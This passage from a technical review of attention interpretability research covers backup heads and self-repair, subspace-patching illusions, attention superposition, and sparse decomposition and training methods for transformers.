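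Possibly 30 per cent of the repair comes from the final normalisation step and not from any other head or MLP. Removing a head's output tends to make the residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, and no other component responds, then:

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

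For example, if the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r is 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 per cent rise in the scale makes the head's effect look more than a third smaller than it is.

Removing heads can be a misleading test of what they do, as the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small show. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers reduces the 2.57 gap between the two names' scores by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

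To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head from the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. The probability that a known backup ranked above another head was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The probability was only 0.40 when they replaced the main heads in this test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular.

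### Backups or counterweights?

The word "backup" suggests that a component switches on when another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it was responding in the same way all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured the contributions of other components, which roughly followed a straight line:

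contribution = own part + slope × signal

The signal is 1 in a normal run, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the wrong one. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. If its own part is 0.5 and its slope is −1.5, it contributes −1 in a normal run and 0.5 when the signal is removed. If its own part is 1.5 and its slope is the same, it contributes 0 in a normal run and 1.5 after the removal, so it looks like an inactive backup that has switched on. In both cases, the component follows the same rule before and after the removal.

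Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted the results at levels in between, which is evidence against a sudden switch. In the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. However, the main experiments cover only one task, and the researchers chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights could differ elsewhere.

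Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers also partly reverse each other in normal runs. This happened in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the layers' outputs. The later layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output, so weakening the earlier layer would also weaken the correction. This can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern.

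Compensation can also occur when heads are damaged but still active. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports this in Pythia-410M when some heads are damaged by storing each of their weights in only 4 bits.

A small effect from removing a head therefore doesn't show that the head does little in a normal run. A large effect shows that the model depends on the head for those prompts, but not what the head contributes.

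### Edits that open an unused route

To find out what a component contributes, researchers often replace only one direction within its activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the model's answer can change as expected even when the model does not store the relevant information along that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, using three hidden units:

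hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries information from the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and replace the part of its hidden state along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the corresponding part from a run on 5, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs on 5. The edit does this by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second, and it leaves the third unchanged.

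Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream to change the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. A fall of more than 100 per cent in the table means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the correct one.

| Replaced activation | Fall in the gap between the names' scores | Answers changed to the wrong name |
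|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it nearly halved the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the edit mostly created a route that the model doesn't normally use. The residual-stream direction passed a similar test, in which the preference fell by 127.5 per cent.

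Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a correct explanation. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the information in the small network. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, the same edit raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly count the third unit as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden units can swap the directions' roles. They consider it more meaningful in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

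Wu and colleagues also treat changing 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP, which seems too strong. The correct name usually starts with odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7 per cent fall in the logit gap would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a large change but would rarely reverse the answer.

The two groups agree on the main practical result. Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream, where their trained direction changed 70 per cent of answers. When they searched the output of each head in the relevant layer separately, they could not change any answers. The signal seems to be spread across several heads, so testing one head alone can show no effect even if that head contributes to the signal.

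### Four kinds of evidence

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how far several kinds of evidence support one another, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The table shows Qwen's results on questions that involve adding or subtracting clock times.

| Evidence | Test | Result |
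|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove five selected heads | The correct answer's log-probability falls by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to identify the kind of question from the heads' activations | Accuracy of 77 to 91 per cent across Qwen's selected sets of heads |
| Same-prompt repair | Restore the leading head's normal activation while the model reads the question | Repairs 82 per cent of the damage |
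| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the head's activation from an addition question to a subtraction question | The log-probability of the addition question's answer rises by 1.209 |

In the last result, the rise of 1.209 makes the answer about 3.4 times as probable. When Quirke used a control activation from a question with the same operation as the target, the rise was 1.338. The activation therefore seems to carry general information about the prompt instead of an instruction to add, so the first rise alone is not enough to show a successful transfer or to call this an "addition head".

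Quirke reports eight cases, including this one, in which restoring heads' activations during the question repaired most of the damage. None passed the transfer test. For example, restoring one head in Llama repaired all the damage on questions about digits, but moving its activation to another prompt changed the score by only 0.001. Another head, in Qwen, seemed important for arithmetic, but further tests showed it supported the model's answers more generally.

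The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. Each type had 25 questions, all with fixed wording, and Quirke doesn't give complete confidence intervals for the transfer results. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise, but the lack of a clear advantage over the control undermines the claim that the head transfers addition.

A failed transfer could also mean that the method can't detect the information, so Quirke tested the method on cases where a transferable state was known to exist. Adding a known function vector to the residual stream of an incomplete prompt raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 per cent. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar edit overrode the prompt, raising the success rate from 4 to 94 per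 cent, compared with 33 per cent for the best random control. But only one of three training runs produced a state usable for this test.

The main tests move the activation of a single head in a large model against an explicit instruction, and neither control does this. The failures therefore don't prove that the heads lack a transferable state. The state could also be spread across more heads than Quirke moved together.

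Some roles do transfer, since the queries of filter heads in Llama-70B still worked when moved to another prompt. But those experiments used a much larger model than Quirke's and moved only queries, while Quirke's moved the heads' outputs. A head could therefore fail Quirke's test and still have a query that works in another prompt.

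## Are there better units of analysis than single heads?

A head that performs several unrelated behaviours, as the line-width head does, has no single correct label. A behaviour can also be spread across several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, so that no one head explains it. If either is common, a list of heads and their roles will be a poor description of an attention layer.

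Unlike a neuron, a head can perform several functions without superposition, because it can write the output of each one along a different direction. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head is also in superposition with other heads. If it isn't, it should be possible to split the head into three smaller ones without considering the rest of the layer.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for attention superposition is. In 2025, *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reported significant evidence of it. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. The heads that predict line breaks don't qualify, because each of them makes sense by itself.

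### Matches that need many dimensions

Even the right unit may be hard to describe. A 64-dimensional head's QK matrix can have 64 singular modes, so an attention score can depend on 64 pairs of directions at once.

One behaviour might need more than one mode. Suppose, for example, that a head has to match each of three tokens with itself but has only one mode. The score for query token i and key token j is then a_i × b_j, where a_i is the amount of the mode's query direction in token i and b_j is the amount of its key direction in token j. If a_i is positive, the key with the largest b scores highest, and if a_i is negative, the key with the smallest b does. At most two of the three tokens can therefore score highest with themselves.

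With two dimensions, any number of tokens can match themselves if their vectors lie around a circle, as with the line widths described earlier. But with 100 tokens spaced evenly on the circle, each token's score with its nearest neighbours is 0.998 times its score with itself. To match exact words from a large vocabulary, a head needs either very long vectors or more dimensions.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from simple parts, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. With one-dimensional features, they struggled to match the patterns closely while keeping far fewer features active than the head has dimensions. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. Some were interpretable, such as one for induction on surnames and one for words about directions. Jermyn and colleagues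 suspect that one-dimensional features are unsuited to the problem, but they couldn't rule out a fault in their training method. Luger and colleagues think that most units might need only two to six dimensions, which people could probably interpret, but that some might need nearly as many as a whole head.

### Replacing heads with single-direction features

Three methods replace the heads of a layer with a large set of learned features, each of which writes along a single direction.

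The simplest alternative to single heads is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the attention layer's output. Because this output is the sum of the heads' outputs, the SAE can find a feature that several heads write jointly. Jermyn and colleagues found interpretable features this way, including some for induction. However, different heads can supply the same feature on different prompts, and the feature's activations show where the information arrived but not where it came from.

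A multitoken transcoder represents both ends of the movement. It computes how active a feature is at each source position, then moves that activity using a mixture of the model's own attention weights:

activity at position t = sum over positions s of (c_1 A_1(t, s) + c_2 A_2(t, s) + …) × f(s)

Here f(s) is the feature's activity at the source, A_1(t, s) is head 1's attention weight from t to s, and the c's are learned numbers that are the same for every text. If two heads give the source weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the c's are 0.5 and 1, and f(s) is 2, the source contributes (0.3 + 0.2) × 2 = 1. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

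When Jermyn and colleagues limited each transcoder feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also linked unrelated tokens more often. The researchers treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, but a feature that can combine heads might also fit better just because several heads do similar things.

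He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and learned new queries and keys. Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of an attention layer. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and 64 of them are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, several units together identify a number. In the prompt "36+62=", three of them attend to 36. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

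| Method | Source of the attention weights | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | The model's own heads | Why the heads attend where they do, and which heads supply a feature |
| Multitoken transcoder | A fixed mixture of the model's own heads for each feature | Why the heads attend where they do |
| Lorsa | New queries and keys | What each query and key match on, and whether the original heads match in the same way |

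Lorsa still has the problem of dimensions. He et al. found that the reconstruction became much worse when queries and keys had fewer than 64 dimensions, the size of the original heads. They therefore kept the full size and had groups of 64 units share the same queries and keys. These queries and keys also differ from the model's. Lorsa left 11.3 per cent of the variance in the output unexplained when it learned its queries and keys from scratch, and 12.4 per cent when it had to use the model's. An explanation of why a Lorsa unit attends to a token may therefore not apply to the model.

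All three methods break up behaviours that move many kinds of information. A single-direction feature can copy only one kind of token, whereas an induction head can copy almost any. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa has separate induction units for "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text, although one rule describes them all. Jermyn and colleagues looked for natural groups by clustering transcoder features that use similar mixtures of heads. Cluster sizes varied smoothly, with no clear division between narrow behaviours and broad ones such as copying, so it isn't obvious which features to group together.

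He and colleagues also traced the Lorsa units in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. About half the units got at least 90 per cent of their output from one head, a quarter needed two heads to reach that level, and the rest needed three or more. The main text gives a lower figure for units spread over several heads, about a quarter. A unit that spans several heads isn't necessarily hidden. An induction unit for "you" comes almost equally from two recognisable induction heads, so it isn't the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

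A layer may also be too small a unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the values of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error.

### Splitting the query and key matrices

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of imitating its outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a version called VPD to a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and trains the components so that as few as possible matter on any given input. A query or key component can span all the heads in a layer. After training, the second layer had only 15 active query components and 48 active key components, which makes 720 possible pairs.

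One of these pairs produces previous-token behaviour in several heads. Both components are active on nearly every token, and they interact most strongly when the query and key are close together. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query components hardly changed the average attention. The heads seem to read different information from those tokens, but the evidence is weak. The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation. This pair makes some heads attend to nearby punctuation and another attend to punctuation much further back. A full description therefore still needs to mention the heads.

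This is good causal evidence that one behaviour can span several heads. It does not meet Luger and colleagues' test, however, because the strongest of these heads puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, a pattern visible from that head alone.

A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as more or less ready for larger models. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues reported much less encouraging results. They showed a language model four examples on which a component is active and a fifth from a different component, then asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

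| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues' method ties each component to a feature in the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, whereas VPD relies on the model's final output. Cao and colleagues ran the VPD comparison themselves, but VPD also stayed near chance in the larger models under a more favourable definition of when a component is active.

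The test covered one matrix in each model, and none was a query or key matrix. Cao and colleagues' evidence on query-key pairs comes from GPT-2 small. No one has yet shown that either method produces readable query-key components in a large model.

### Training models to use fewer connections

Instead of looking for simple parts in a complicated model, researchers can train the model to be simpler. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished model and train it to attend to fewer positions. They add a gate to each possible connection between two tokens in a head:

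head output = sum over positions j of gate j × weight j × value j

Each gate is either 0 or 1, and the probability that it is open rises with the dot product of the query and key. Training reduces the expected number of open gates as long as the model's loss stays near a chosen target. If the loss rises above the target, the objective gives more weight to prediction.

| Model | Connections left | Original loss | Target loss |
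|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, so perplexity rose by about 2 per cent in GPT-2 and 4 per cent in OLMo. A head keeps fewer than ten connections on average in a passage of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2. Some of the lost connections may have been to attention sinks, because a head can now output nothing by closing all its gates.

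The remaining circuits are much smaller. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query-key pairs accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", while the same analysis of the original model involved more than forty heads.

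Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed connections between a model's parts rather than between tokens. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

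One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only nine connections:

1. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key. Its query at the final token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark.
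3. The head uses the second signal as its value, which tells the model which mark to write.

The query and key match along a single dimension here, so one sentence can describe the match completely. A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

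Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and the circuits for harder tasks still contained parts with several roles.

### Does the simpler model work like the original?

A simplified model can give the same answers as the original but compute them differently. When Draye and colleagues' copying circuit shrinks from 61 heads to 9, the other 52 may have been redundant all along, or the extra training may have moved their functions to other parts of the model. The simplified model could have a similar loss to the original in either case.

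Draye and colleagues note that their "opposite" circuit agrees with the one that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using QK attribution, but the two agree only partially. In Claude, "opposite" features acted through the query, while in the sparse GPT-2 they act mainly through the key. Because the models are different, the comparison neither shows that the extra training changed the mechanism nor gives strong evidence that the mechanism stayed the same.

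A better test is to use the sparse model to predict something new about a dense one. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. One of its heads spreads its attention evenly over the text, so its output depends on the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one open bracket in 10. The circuit should therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and the sparse model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

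Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using learned maps called bridges to translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. This sharply raised the probability that the dense model would close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on predicting colons had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

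A small circuit can leave out most of a model's computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces how its model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Six components alone gave "her" a probability of 0.90, higher than the full model's 0.59. But when the researchers switched the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant components back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 components held up much better under this test.

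This matters less if people use the simplified model itself, because the explanation then describes the model that gives the answers. That may be realistic for sparse attention, which raised perplexity by only a few per cent, but not for weight-sparse versions of the most capable models. Gao and colleagues instead suggest training sparse models on a narrow range of behaviour, such as refusing requests or deceiving users, with bridges to a large model.
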